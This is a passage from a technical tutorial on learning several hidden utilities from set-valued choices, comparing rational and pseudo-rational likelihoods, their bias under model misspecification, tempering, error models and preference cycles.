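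At σ = 1 the rational likelihood can still put the rejection of option 3 down to error, because the compromise is only 0.5 ahead of each kept option on the utility where it leads. With smaller errors this explanation fails:

| σ | Rational, both choices | Pseudo-rational, both choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Limit as σ → 0 | 0 | 1 |

All of these values are for fixed utilities, and the tutorial's remark that the choices "are not Pareto rationalisable" holds only for those utilities. If option 3 also had the utilities (−2, −2), the same two choices would fit the Pareto rule perfectly. The bias begins because a program that learns with the rational likelihood can lower option 3's utilities in this way.

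### What the pseudo-rational likelihood lets through

Without noise, equation 5.9 gives the value 1 to the set that the pseudo-rational rule selects, but also to other sets. For example, from the menu a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.4, 0.4), a pseudo-rational chooser keeps only a and b.

If the recorded choice is {a, b}, the kept-pair factor is 1 because neither option dominates the other. The rejection factor for c is 1 because a beats it on the first utility and b beats it on the second. If the recorded choice is {a, b, c}, all three kept-pair factors are 1 because no option dominates another, and there are no rejected options to check. Equation 5.9 therefore gives both sets the value 1, although only {a, b} is pseudo-rational.

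The reason is the kept-pair factor, which equation 5.9 shares with the rational likelihood. It requires only that kept options do not dominate each other, whereas the pseudo-rational rule requires each of them to be best on some utility. Under the new rejection factor, an option that is best on some utility can't be rejected, because no other option beats it on that utility. But this factor doesn't limit what else is in the chosen set. Without noise, equation 5.9 therefore gives the value 1 to any chosen set that includes the best option on each utility and has no member that dominates another.

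On a large menu, the pseudo-rational likelihood can give many chosen sets the value 1. If two options are each best on one utility and the other eight are compromises, none of which dominates another, Alice may keep or reject each compromise. The pseudo-rational likelihood therefore gives the value 1 to 2⁸ = 256 chosen sets, while the rational likelihood gives it to only one.

Some of these sets would not come from either rule. For example, if the menu also includes e = (0.3, 0.3), which c dominates, Equation 5.9 gives the value 1 to the set {a, b, e}, in which Alice keeps e but rejects the better compromise, c.

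We could enforce the pseudo-rational rule by replacing the kept-pair factors with a stricter factor for each kept option x:

1 − ∏ₖ [1 − ∏_{y ∈ A, y ≠ x} bₖ(x, y)]

This is the probability that on some utility x beats every other option on the menu. With σ = 0.2, the menu of a, b and c then gives the following values:

| Chosen set | Rational (5.5) | Pseudo-rational (5.9) | With the stricter factor |
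|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0.045 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| {a, b, c} | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.003 |

The stricter version would be a sharper test of the pseudo-rational rule, but it would fit Pareto-rational choosers poorly. Somebody who keeps all three options because none dominates another gets a value of 0.003, and the model could explain her choice only if we added a third utility on which c is best. Equation 5.9 as printed can describe both kinds of chooser with the same two utilities, so it is the safer assumption when we do not know which rule a person follows. Benavoli and Azzimonti chose it for this reason when they modelled a student who picked among drawings of ellipses.

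They also acknowledge that the pseudo-rational likelihood is less informative if the choices are Pareto-rational, and recommend the rational likelihood in that case. When Alice rejects c and keeps a and b, the rational likelihood implies that a or b is probably better than c on both utilities. The pseudo-rational likelihood (equation 5.9) implies only that c is probably not the best on either. When she keeps c, the two likelihoods agree, and both imply that c probably isn't dominated by a or b.

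### Totals above and below one

For fixed utilities, the probabilities of all the sets Alice could choose from a menu should add up to 1. Without noise, the values from equation 5.9 add up to 2 on the menu of a, b and c, because {a, b} and {a, b, c} both get the value 1. The values from the rational likelihood add up to 1 without noise, but not when σ is positive.

The simplest case has three equally good options and one utility. Every bₖ is then 1/2. Any set with two or more kept options has the value 0, because with one utility the kept-pair factor is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. A set with a single option has the value 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, because that option has to beat two others. There are three such sets, so the total is 3/4.

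The missing quarter is the probability of a cycle. Three independent comparisons between equal options have eight equally likely outcomes. In six of them, one option beats both others. In the other two, the options form a cycle (a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, or the reverse), so every option is beaten and no chosen set fits. With two utilities and three equal options, the total is 31/32 for the rational likelihood and 37/32 for the pseudo-rational one.

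When there is one utility, we can avoid the problem by giving each option a single error per menu instead of a separate error for each comparison. An option's error then stays the same whichever option it is compared with, so Alice's perceived scores form a ranking, which cannot contain a cycle. Each of three equal options comes top with probability 1/3 rather than 1/4, and the three probabilities sum to 1. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, for one utility, the formula with independent comparisons never gives a larger value than the one with shared errors. They warn that using either formula in place of the other may bias the posterior.

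They think the right error model depends on the case. They argue that it makes little sense to suppose that a buyer who can read a laptop's exact specifications observes its utility with random noise. More plausibly, she cannot tell two similar laptops apart, which is how they interpret the errors in the rational likelihood. When measurements are noisy, the shared errors describe the situation better.

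The totals matter because they vary with the utilities. If they were constant, they would cancel when we compute the posterior. Suppose Alice keeps a and b, and we want to know whether c is a compromise at (0.4, 0.4) or a bad option at (−1, −1). Without noise, equation 5.9 gives the value 1 in both cases, so her choice doesn't help us decide. If we divided each value by its total, the compromise would get 1/2 and the bad option would still get 1, giving a likelihood ratio of two to one in favour of the bad option. This correction assumes that a chooser facing the compromise is as likely to keep it as to reject it. Without the correction, equation 5.9 is closer to a measure of how compatible the choices are with given utilities than to a probability of those choices.

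A model can avoid the issue by building the division into its likelihood. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) does this for users who select any non-empty subset of a group of images. It treats the selection of each image as an independent event, multiplies the probabilities for the selected images and divides by the sum of these products over all non-empty subsets. This gives a proper distribution, but the model has only one utility, so it can't represent two images as incomparable. Doing the same by brute force for the rational or pseudo-rational likelihood would take a lot of computation, because the program would have to evaluate every possible chosen set again whenever it changed the utilities. A menu of three options has seven such sets, and a menu of ten has 1,023.

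### From the likelihood to a posterior

To infer the utilities, we combine either likelihood with the Gaussian process priors. The priors are independent, so before we have any data, knowing how Alice rates softness doesn't help us predict how she rates taste. Her choices make the two utilities dependent. If she keeps both almond and banana, and one utility is higher for almond, the other must be higher for banana.

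For pairwise comparisons with one utility and the probit likelihood, the posterior has an exact formula. It is a skewed variant of the Gaussian process, and a program can draw samples from it efficiently. For chosen sets with several utilities, no exact formula is available, so the program has to approximate the posterior.

Laplace's approximation, a common method for Gaussian process models, finds the peak of the posterior and centres a normal distribution there. The distribution's width in each direction depends on how sharply the posterior curves downwards. The method runs into difficulty here because the utilities have no labels. Swapping the first and second utilities everywhere leaves all the products over k unchanged, and therefore the likelihood too. Any solution fits equally well with its utilities in a different order, which gives two equivalent arrangements for two utilities and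 120 for five.

A single choice is enough to show what this does to the curvature. Suppose Alice keeps both options from the menu {x, y}, there are two utilities, and σ = 1. If both utilities rank the options equal, the likelihood is 0.5. Now give each utility a gap of 1:

- If both gaps favour the same option, the likelihood falls to 0.27.
- If one favours x and the other favours y, it rises to 0.73, whichever utility favours which option.

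The point of equality is thus a saddle between two mirror-image solutions, where the surface curves downwards in one direction and upwards in another. A normal distribution falls away from its centre in every direction, so it cannot match this shape. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that Laplace's approximation is not well defined for these models, because the log-likelihood in general has this mixed curvature.

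They use variational inference instead. The program starts with a family of normal distributions over the utilities and adjusts the parameters until the distribution is as close as possible to the posterior. The symmetry affects this method too, but only in that it settles on one of the mirror images. This loses no information, since the others contain the same utilities in a different order. The output doesn't show which utility is taste and which is softness, so a person has to work this out by looking at the options that score well on each.

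In the 2023 version, the fit starts from the most probable utilities and takes 5,000 steps. To reduce computation, it uses one covariance parameter per option, so 60 options need 60 parameters instead of the 1,830 in a full covariance matrix. The tutorial adds some parameters for correlations between utilities, because the choices create these correlations.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a learner that has to infer another agent's two hidden utilities. Using the rational likelihood and 100 choices among 60 options, the learner recovered the utilities up to an increasing transformation, which is the most we could expect from choices that reveal only order. In such a result, the sizes of the gaps between utilities come mainly from the prior and σ.

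To compute either likelihood, the program needs one normal probability per utility for each pair of kept options and for each pair of a kept and a rejected option. If Alice keeps five of ten options and has two utilities, there are 10 pairs of the first kind and 25 of the second, so the program computes 70 probabilities for that menu. The two likelihoods differ only in how they combine these probabilities, so switching from one to the other adds almost no computing time. The prior needs a matrix for each utility with a row and a column for every option in the data, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of options. For large datasets, Benavoli and Azzimonti suggest approximating the matrices and working with random samples of the menus, the utilities and the options within each menu.

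Menus and chosen sets of different sizes are awkward to process in batches. Benavoli and colleagues therefore pad the kept options with copies of an imaginary option, whose utility is minus infinity, until all the lists have the same length. The imaginary option has no chance of dominating anything, so each copy just multiplies the likelihood by 1. The padding also works for equation 5.9, because every rejected option is certain to beat the imaginary one. Azzimonti and Benavoli's Python library, *prefGP*, includes both likelihoods.

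### The neural network that came first

The idea of learning several utilities from chosen sets with the Pareto rule comes from *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings* (Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier, 2020). A program that learns a single utility can predict a chosen set by taking a fixed number of top options, whatever the menu, or by taking every option above a threshold, which judges each option without regard to the others on the menu. Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier instead trained a neural network to turn each option's features into a point with several coordinates, one per utility, and predicted that the chooser would keep the options whose points were undominated.

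Their model has no likelihood. It minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the points fit the observed choices, and the two main parts of the loss correspond to the two conditions of the Pareto rule. One part penalises any option that dominates a kept option or comes close to doing so. The other applies to each rejected option y:

min over x ≠ y of ∑ₖ max(0, 1 + uₖ(y) − uₖ(x))

Each term of the sum is zero if x beats y on utility k by at least 1. The sum therefore measures how far x is from dominating y by that margin, and the minimum selects the option that comes closest.

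This has the same structure as the rational likelihood, since one option has to beat y on every utility. If Alice keeps almond (9, 2) and banana (3, 8) and rejects cocoa (5, 5), almond falls short by 4 on softness and banana by 3 on taste, so the loss is 3. To get a pseudo-rational version, we would swap the order of the minimum and the sum, so that we look for the best rival on each utility separately. Almond beats cocoa by enough on taste, and banana does so on softness, so the loss drops to 0. The swap never increases the loss, for the same reason that equation 5.9 is never smaller than equation 5.5.

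Under Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier's slightly different definition, an option dominates another if it is at least as good on every utility and better on at least one. The difference matters only when two options tie exactly on some utility, which has probability zero under the usual Gaussian process priors.

They tested the network on 14 problems from research on multi-objective optimisation, using 40,960 simulated menus of ten options for each problem. They measured performance by averaging the share of kept options and the share of rejected options that the network classified correctly. This average exceeded 90% on five of the problems, compared with 50% for random selection. The loss also had a term that kept similar options close together in utility space, and performance fell significantly when they removed it. In the later models, the Gaussian process prior keeps the utilities of similar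 options close.

Benavoli, Piga and Azzimonti (2021), in *Choice functions based multi-objective Bayesian optimisation*, replaced the loss with a likelihood and the network with Gaussian processes. They had in mind factories where trained staff can pick out the better products but have never written down their criteria. In their likelihood, each option has its own random error on each utility, so the program must average over the possible errors of every rejected option. The 2023 model instead uses independent errors for each comparison, which removes the averaging and gives the current rational likelihood. The tutorial added equation 5.9, which has no counterpart in the 2023 model.

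In their 2023 paper, Benavoli and colleagues also repeated the benchmark on ten problems, and the Gaussian process model predicted held-out choices significantly better than the network. They attribute this to the way the two models fit the data. In a small test, they simulated 500 pairwise choices from one utility and trained the network to learn two. From two random starting points it reached two different solutions, and neither reproduced the choices. Their own model correctly learned two utilities that coincided. A network can change the utilities only through its weights, so improving the fit for one option may worsen it for others, whereas the variational method directly adjusts the utility of each option in the data. Both benchmarks used simulated choosers who followed the Pareto rule exactly, so they compare how well the models fit when the assumed rule is correct.

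## Why does the rational likelihood give biased utilities?

Benavoli and Azzimonti demonstrate the bias with a simulation in which they know the right answer. Alice again chooses among cupcakes that differ only in butter, and each of her two utilities is a known curve over the amount of butter. They drew 60 amounts at random between −0.25 and 1.25 (the scale is artificial, so negative butter does no harm), formed 200 random menus of three cupcakes, and worked out which ones an error-free Alice would keep. The program saw only the menus and the chosen sets, and had to recover the two curves. They report three fits:

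| Rule behind the choices | Likelihood used to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-rational | Rational | The learned curves agree with the true ones and cross near the middle of the range |
| Pseudo-rational | Rational | The curves cross in the wrong place |
| Pseudo-rational | Pseudo-rational | The program recovers the utilities |

In the failed fit, the error affects both the average curves and the individual posterior samples, so the stated uncertainty doesn't indicate the right answer. Benavoli and Azzimonti attribute the failure to the choice rule, saying that the learned model is "biased" because the data are not Pareto-rational. They don't report the fourth combination, Pareto-rational choices with the pseudo-rational likelihood.

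This is thin evidence for a general claim, because it comes from one pair of curves judged by eye. The tutorial does not report a numerical measure of error, the rate of correct predictions on new menus, or the number of menus on which the two rules disagree.

The crossing point is also an awkward measure of bias. Both likelihoods compare options only within one utility, so adding 1 to the whole taste curve moves its crossing with the softness curve but leaves every probability unchanged. The prior sets the height of each curve by centring it on zero. A shifted crossing could therefore be harmless in principle, but it probably isn't here, because the other two fits used the same kind of prior and matched the true curves. Counting the pairs of cupcakes that each learned curve ranks in the wrong order would have shown whether the shift matters.

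The case for the bias is stronger than this one experiment, because we can derive it from the formulas.

### How a rejected compromise distorts the fit

When a pseudo-rational Alice rejects a compromise option, one kept option beats it on taste and a different one beats it on softness. The rational likelihood requires a single kept option to beat it on both. No option does under Alice's true utilities, so the rejection looks like a mistake. The program can make the rejection look less like a mistake by changing the estimated utilities, most directly by lowering the compromise option's utility.

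The four options used earlier to compare the likelihoods show how strong this effect is. Alice keeps options at (0.2, −1.5) and (−1.5, 0.2) and rejects a compromise at (−1, −1). With σ = 1, if the program lowers the compromise to (−2, −2), where both kept options dominate it, the rational likelihood of the choice rises from 0.43 to 0.82, a factor of about 1.9. The pseudo-rational likelihood rises from 0.77 to 0.91, a factor of 1.17.

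These factors multiply across menus. If Alice makes ten such choices, the rational likelihood favours the lower position by about 630 to 1, and the pseudo-rational likelihood by about 5 to 1. A prior concentrated on moderate utilities can outweigh odds of 5 to 1 but not 630 to 1.

The gap widens when Alice makes fewer errors:

| σ | Gain from lowering the compromise: rational | Gain from lowering the compromise: pseudo-rational |
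|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 81 | 1.00 |

The rational model distorts the utilities more when the chooser is more careful, because the rejection can then no longer be explained as a random mistake. The pseudo-rational likelihood already accounts for the rejection, so distorting the utilities would barely improve its fit.

If the program estimates σ as well, it can also attribute mistakes to Alice, even though she makes none. Its estimates of her preferences then become less certain on menus where she is perfectly predictable.

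The distortion can also fall on an option other than the compromise. If we leave the compromise at (−1, −1) and raise the first kept option's second utility from −1.5 to −0.5, that option dominates the compromise, and the rational likelihood of the choice becomes about 1.2 times as large. Which option's utilities the program changes depends on the other menus and on the prior, so an analyst can't correct the result afterwards by adding a fixed bonus to every option that looks like a compromise.

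The prior also spreads the error. With the kernel from the butter example, lowering the utility of one recipe by 1 lowers the expected utility of a recipe one length-scale away by 0.61, if we know nothing else about it. In the cupcake simulation, the 200 menus contain at most 600 of the 1,770 possible pairs, so for most pairs the program has no direct evidence and must rely on smoothness. It can therefore lower its estimate of a cupcake's utility because Alice rejected a similar one.

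Menus where Alice keeps the compromise work against this. She keeps it in any pair where the other option doesn't dominate it, and in a menu of three if the third option is poor enough. The program then has to fit some choices that point to a low utility for the compromise and others that point to a high one.

### Choices that no utilities can fit

The earlier example of a pseudo-rational chooser who breaks Expansion shows how badly this can go. Suppose Alice is that chooser: her first utility ranks the options a, c, b from best to worst, her second ranks them b, c, a, and she makes no errors. We show her four menus, which together make up one round:

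- from {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}, she keeps both options;
- from {a, b, c}, she keeps a and b.

No list of utilities reproduces these choices under the Pareto rule, but we can work out how close the rational likelihood can get. Let p be the model's probability that a dominates c, and q its probability that b dominates c. Let x = (1 − p)(1 − q).

1. On {a, c}, the likelihood is 1 minus p minus the probability that c dominates a, so it is at most 1 − p. In the same way, it is at most 1 − q on {b, c}. The two together contribute at most x.
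2. On {a, b, c}, the rejection factor for c is the probability that at least one of a and b dominates it, which is 1 − x.
3. The only other factors concern the pair a and b, which Alice keeps twice. They are at most 1.

The rational likelihood of one round is therefore at most x(1 − x), which has a maximum of 1/4 at x = 1/2. This limit doesn't depend on σ or the number of utilities, so following the tutorial's advice to give the model at least as many utilities as Alice has criteria cannot raise the likelihood above 1/4. The likelihood of all ten rounds together is below one in a million, although Alice does the same thing every time.

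The model can get as close to 1/4 as we like. We give a a very large lead on the first utility and b a very large lead on the second, and place c ahead of a on the second utility, and of b on the first, by only 0.54σ. Then p and q are both 0.29, and the model predicts Alice's choices as follows:

| Menu | What Alice always keeps | Probability under the symmetric best fit |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | both | 1 |
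| {a, c} | both | 0.71 |
| {b, c} | both | 0.71 |
| {a, b, c} | a and b | 0.50 |

The pseudo-rational likelihood has no such limit. If we give it Alice's true rankings and space neighbouring options 3σ apart, it gives a round a value of 0.99, and wider spacing brings this closer to 1. Part of this advantage comes from the fact that the values from equation 5.9 add up to 2 on the last menu. If we divided by this total, the value of a round would approach 1/2 instead of 1. The best rational fit's total is already 1, so after this correction the pseudo-rational likelihood would still be twice as high per round, or about a thousand times as high over ten rounds.

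In the symmetric fit, c is still in its true position, ahead of a on one utility and of b on the other, though by too little. This depends on the mix of menus. Suppose we show Alice the menu of three m times for each time we show her the pairs. The limit becomes x(1 − x)^m, which is largest at x = 1/(m + 1):

| Menus of three per set of pairs | Predicted chance that she keeps both a and c from {a, c} | Inferred position of c against a on the second utility |
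|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.54σ ahead |
| 3 | 0.50 | level |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.48σ behind |

In the last row, the program infers the wrong order. It ranks a and b above c on both utilities, although Alice would keep c if it were offered with either one. A system that acted on this result would withhold c from her even when only one of a and b was available.

This reversal does not depend on the fit being symmetric. When m exceeds 3, the best x is below 1/4, which is possible only if p or q exceeds 1/2. A product of probabilities exceeds 1/2 only if every factor does, so a or b must then have a higher inferred value than c on every utility. Two analysts who study Alice with different questionnaires can therefore reach different conclusions about c, even with unlimited data. With the correct choice rule, the mix of menus would affect only how quickly they reached the same conclusion.

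If we showed Alice only pairs, no bias would arise from this source, because the two likelihoods are identical on menus of two.

### Why more data do not help

Statisticians have studied this situation in general since the 1960s. The log-likelihood is a sum with one term per observation, so its average settles down as the data accumulate. Write g for the process that really generates the choices, p(y | u) for the probability that the model gives to an observation y under utilities u, and E for the average over g. Lecture notes from Stanford University split the long-run average as follows:

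E[log p(y | u)] = E[log g(y)] − KL(g ‖ p(· | u))

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the true log-probability of an observation exceeds the model's. It is zero if the model reproduces the process exactly and positive otherwise. The first term on the right doesn't depend on u, so the utilities that fit best in the long run are those with the smallest divergence. These are the true utilities if the model is right, but if it is wrong, they are only the ones that bring the model closest to the process, and may not be the true utilities.

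Our Alice always makes the same choices, so the divergence is minus the logarithm of the likelihood. For one round it is at least log 4, or 1.39, whatever utilities we try. More rounds don't reduce this minimum, but they increase the odds in favour of whichever wrong answer fits better. If one set of utilities gives a round probability 0.25 and another gives it 0.20, the odds after 50 rounds are about 70,000 to 1 in favour of the first.

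Halbert White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that the maximum likelihood estimate from a wrong model still converges to a limit as the sample grows. That limit may be wrong for the quantities the analyst cares about, and the standard significance tests are invalid. So an estimate that stabilises with more data is not evidence that the model is correct.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, had already shown that a Bayesian posterior ends up confined to a set that may contain more than one point. The posterior need not settle into a fixed distribution over that set.

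Our example has many wrong answers of this kind that fit equally well. The limit of 1/4 depends only on x, and many combinations of p and q give x = 1/2. In the symmetric fit, both are 0.29, but p = 0.5 with q close to 0 fits just as well. Then a and c have the same second utility, while c has a much higher first utility than b. We can't distinguish between these accounts of Alice from the data, however many rounds we observe, so the prior determines which one we favor.

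Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, described the shape of the posterior when there is a single best wrong answer. Under regularity conditions, it approaches a normal distribution that narrows around that answer. We can watch something similar happen to x. Suppose that we start with all values of x between 0 and 1 equally likely, and that each round contributes the factor x(1 − x), as in the best case above. The 95% credible interval, which contains x with probability 0.95 according to the model, then shrinks like this:

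| Rounds | 95% credible interval for x |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

Alice's choices from the pairs fit x = 1 best, while her choice from the menu of three fits x = 0 best. As more of these choices are observed, the posterior concentrates on a value of x that fits neither.

Even as an interval for the best-fitting value in a wrong model, the interval can have the wrong width. Kleijn and van der Vaart give a simple example in which an analyst estimates the mean of some measurements and assumes that their standard deviation is 1. The estimate converges to the true mean, but the interval's width depends on the assumed standard deviation instead of the real one. If the real standard deviation is 2, an interval labelled 95% contains the mean only 67% of the time, and if it is 10, about 16% of the time. If it is less than 1, the interval is too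 wide and contains the mean more than 95% of the time.

A wrong model can put the interval in the wrong place, give it the wrong width, or both. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) describes a milder case, where a normal distribution replaces the true one. The posterior still converges to the true parameter at the usual rate, and only the credible sets are unreliable. The rational likelihood does worse with pseudo-rational choices because it misspecifies the link between utilities and choices, which the program uses to infer utilities from choices.

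A Gaussian process can represent almost any smooth utility, but this flexibility does not avoid the problem, because the limit of 1/4 holds for every utility. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, an earlier paper by Kleijn and van der Vaart, extends the result to models with infinitely many parameters. If the true process lies outside the model, the posterior concentrates near the closest process that the prior allows.

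The approximation doesn't cause the bias either. The tutorial's program uses variational inference, and Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, proved that variational posteriors centre on the same best-fitting but wrong values as exact posteriors. A more exact method is therefore unlikely to remove the bias.

The rational likelihood does not meet all the conditions of these theorems. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) drops the usual smoothness assumptions but requires a concave log-likelihood, which rules out separate peaks. The probit likelihood for a single utility meets this condition, but the rational likelihood for several utilities does not, because swapping the utilities gives mirror-image solutions with a saddle between them. We should therefore read the normal shape as describing the posterior near one peak at most.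 The limit of 1/4 doesn't rely on any of these theorems.

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that in models with a fixed number of parameters, the influence of a wrong prior fades as the sample grows, but more data generally do not reduce the effect of a wrong likelihood. The choice rule therefore deserves more scrutiny than the prior in a program that learns from thousands of choices.

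### Giving the data less weight

A common response to misspecification is to trust the data less. The analyst raises the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1 before combining it with the prior:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w

Statisticians call the result a tempered, fractional or power posterior. With w = 0.1, ten observations count as one, so the posterior is wider.

Tempering makes the program less confident, but in large samples it doesn't reduce the error in its estimate. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that a fixed power changes the limiting variance but not the mean. In our example, tempering 100 rounds with w = 0.1 gives the same interval for x as ten ordinary rounds, 0.30 to 0.70, still centred on 1/2. The centre doesn't move because raising every likelihood to the same power doesn't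 change which utilities have the highest likelihood.

In small samples, tempering can shift the estimate because it gives the prior more influence. Whether that helps depends on the prior. If the prior happens to favour utilities under which c is a compromise, the estimate improves. In the extreme case, w = 0, the bias disappears because the estimate ignores Alice's choices.

Choosing w is difficult. Ray and colleagues simulated a regression with three predictors, fitted a model that left out the most important one, and compared five common ways of setting the power from the data. As the sample size n grew from 100 to 5,000, two methods gave powers that levelled off at a constant. Two versions of Bayesian cross-validation, which select the power that best predicts held-out observations, gave powers that fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. The total weight on the data then stays about the same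 as n grows, so the posterior stops narrowing.

That may be reasonable behaviour for a model known to be wrong. But the omitted predictor in this simulation was unrelated to the other two, so leaving it out added noise without biasing their estimated effects. The simulation therefore tests tempering in the easier case, where the main problem is the width of the interval.

*The Well-Tempered Likelihood* (2026) proposes an interval that stops shrinking when the model is wrong. It divides the usual likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much worse a candidate value fits than the best one, by a measure of how badly the model fits overall. If the model is right, the divisor stays roughly constant and the interval narrows as usual with more data. If the model is wrong, the statistic and the divisor both grow in proportion to the amount of data, so the interval levels off at a finite width.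 Someone using the learned preferences would then at least see that the estimates are uncertain. But the interval would still centre on the best-fitting utilities, which are wrong, and it might not be wide enough to include the true ones.

A single power w also applies to the whole model, and Jewson notes that one value cannot in general give every parameter the right amount of uncertainty. The rational likelihood may be reliable about which option is best for taste but badly wrong about compromises, so a power low enough for the compromises would throw away good information about the rest. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) reviews ways of choosing w and explains that, without an adjustment, the actual coverage of a credible set can be arbitrarily far from its nominal level.

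Jewson also describes the more radical option of replacing the log-likelihood with another measure of fit. Under the log-likelihood, the penalty for an event grows without limit as its predicted probability approaches zero. In the four-option example with σ = 0.2, the rational model with the true utilities gives rejecting the compromise a probability of only 0.012, so a few such choices can outweigh many ordinary ones. Capping the penalty would reduce their influence. But when the model is misspecified, each measure has a different best-fitting wrong answer, and there is no general reason to expect the new one to be closer to what Alice values. Capped measures work well when the surprising observations are rare accidents, but Alice's rejections of compromises are part of how she chooses, so discounting them as outliers discards evidence about her.

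The pseudo-rational likelihood deals with the cause instead, because it stops treating those rejections as surprising.

### When the model of errors is wrong

A program can also learn the wrong utility from a correct choice rule if it models the errors incorrectly. In the room-temperature experiment with drafts, Alice had a single utility and preferred the temperature that felt better, so the choice rule was correct. The probit model still produced the wrong curve and too little uncertainty, because it assumes a new error in every comparison when in fact each temperature had one fixed error.

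The experiment used 80 of the 120 possible comparisons among 16 temperatures, so each temperature appears in ten on average. If a draft makes 19 °C feel worse than it should, it does so in every comparison that includes 19 °C. The probit model treats these comparisons as separate pieces of evidence that Alice dislikes 19 °C, even though the same draft affected them all.

The example with two possible utilities shows the effect on confidence. Cocoa is either better or worse than date by 1, and σ = 1. One pick of cocoa gives odds of 0.84 to 0.16, or 5.3 to 1, that cocoa is better. If Alice picks cocoa ten times with independent errors, the odds are 5.3 to the tenth power, about 18 million to 1. If all ten picks share one error, the last nine add no information, and the odds are still 5.3 to 1. An analyst who assumes independence in that case will be practically certain that cocoa is better,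 although the probability is only 0.84.

Checking the data for contradictions would not reveal the mistake. Every comparison uses the same perceived scores, so Alice's answers follow one ranking, with no reversals or cycles. That ranking reflects her utility plus the drafts, rather than her utility alone. Asking about the remaining 40 pairs would only complete the ranking of the perceived scores.

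The model that handles this correctly gives each temperature two unknown numbers, a utility and an error. The comparisons give information only about their sum. The prior separates the two by assuming that utility varies smoothly with temperature while the errors are unrelated. If 19 °C ranks far below both 18 °C and 20 °C, the dip can be explained as an error caused by a draft. Asking about new temperatures in between would therefore improve the utility estimates more than asking further questions about the old ones. If each temperature appears in only one comparison, no two comparisons share an error, and the two models are equivalent.

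Tempering helps more here than it does against a wrong choice rule. In the cocoa example, setting w = 0.1 makes ten picks with a shared error count as one, which gives exactly the right odds. For the temperatures, no single power would be exactly right, but a lower weight on the data should widen the intervals and let the smooth prior remove some of the false dips.

An analyst can easily make the same mistake when preparing data. A survey may ask people to rank six products, and the analyst may split each ranking into its 15 pairs to use a model for pairwise comparisons. If a respondent misjudged one product, that misjudgment appears in all five pairs that include the product. Benavoli and Azzimonti warn that the posterior will be incorrect if the comparisons are not independent. They offer separate models for rankings, in which each product has one error per ranking.

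## What happens when the data are pairwise choices that form cycles?

Replacing the rational likelihood with the pseudo-rational one makes no difference to a dataset of pairwise choices, because the two always agree on a menu of two. The formulas differ only in the rejection factor, which reduces to the same product when Alice picks x from {x, y}:

- Rational: 1 − [1 − ∏ₖ bₖ(x, y)] = ∏ₖ bₖ(x, y)
- Pseudo-rational: ∏ₖ [1 − bₖ(y, x)] = ∏ₖ bₖ(x, y)

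Pairwise choices can also be inconsistent by forming a cycle, in which Alice picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. Neither choice rule permits this, however many utilities she has. Under both rules, she picks only a from {a, b} if and only if a dominates b. If a dominates b and b dominates c, then a dominates c, so she must pick a over c. Under both likelihoods, a cycle can therefore occur only if at least one of the choices is an error.

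### How well the likelihoods can fit a cycle

With one utility, the three picks have probability Φ(g₁/σ) × Φ(g₂/σ) × Φ(g₃/σ), where the gaps are g₁ = u(a) − u(b), g₂ = u(b) − u(c) and g₃ = u(c) − u(a). We can find the largest possible value in three steps:

1. The gaps add up to zero, because each option's utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.
2. The logarithm of Φ is a concave curve, so its average over three points is no higher than its value at the average of those points.
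3. The average gap is zero and Φ(0) = 1/2, so the product is at most (1/2)³ = 1/8.

Each additional utility multiplies the likelihood of the cycle by at most 1/8, so with d utilities the likelihood is at most (1/8)^d. It reaches this limit only if all three options are equal on every utility. Under either likelihood, the best explanation of a cycle is therefore that Alice doesn't care which option she gets. In a larger dataset, where a, b and c also appear in other comparisons, the cycle pulls their estimated utilities closer together.

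Adding utilities makes the fit worse. The limit is 0.125 with one utility, 0.016 with two and 0.002 with three. If two options are equal on two utilities, the model assigns a probability of 1/4 to each single pick and 1/2 to "both". When the question format doesn't allow "both", half of the probability goes to an impossible answer. The tutorial's advice to include at least as many utilities as Alice has criteria is therefore bad for this kind of data.

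### Where cycles come from

Errors can produce a cycle even if Alice has a single utility. When three options are equally good and her errors are independent, her picks form a cycle one time in four. The chance drops to about 4% if neighbouring options are σ apart. These cycles don't last, since Alice would answer differently if we asked her again.

A cycle can also come from a fixed rule with no errors. Suppose Alice judges three cupcakes on taste, softness and looks, and picks whichever is better on at least two of the three:

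| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | a | b | c |
| Softness | b | c | a |
| Looks | c | a | b |

She picks a over b for its taste and looks, b over c for its taste and softness, and c over a for its softness and looks. She will give the same three answers however often we ask, and she has a clear ranking on every criterion. The likelihoods' best explanation, that she is indifferent among a, b and c, would therefore be quite wrong.

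This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with criteria in place of voters. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. A chooser can also produce a cycle by changing criteria from one comparison to the next. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning for language models, explains cycles in human preferences this way.

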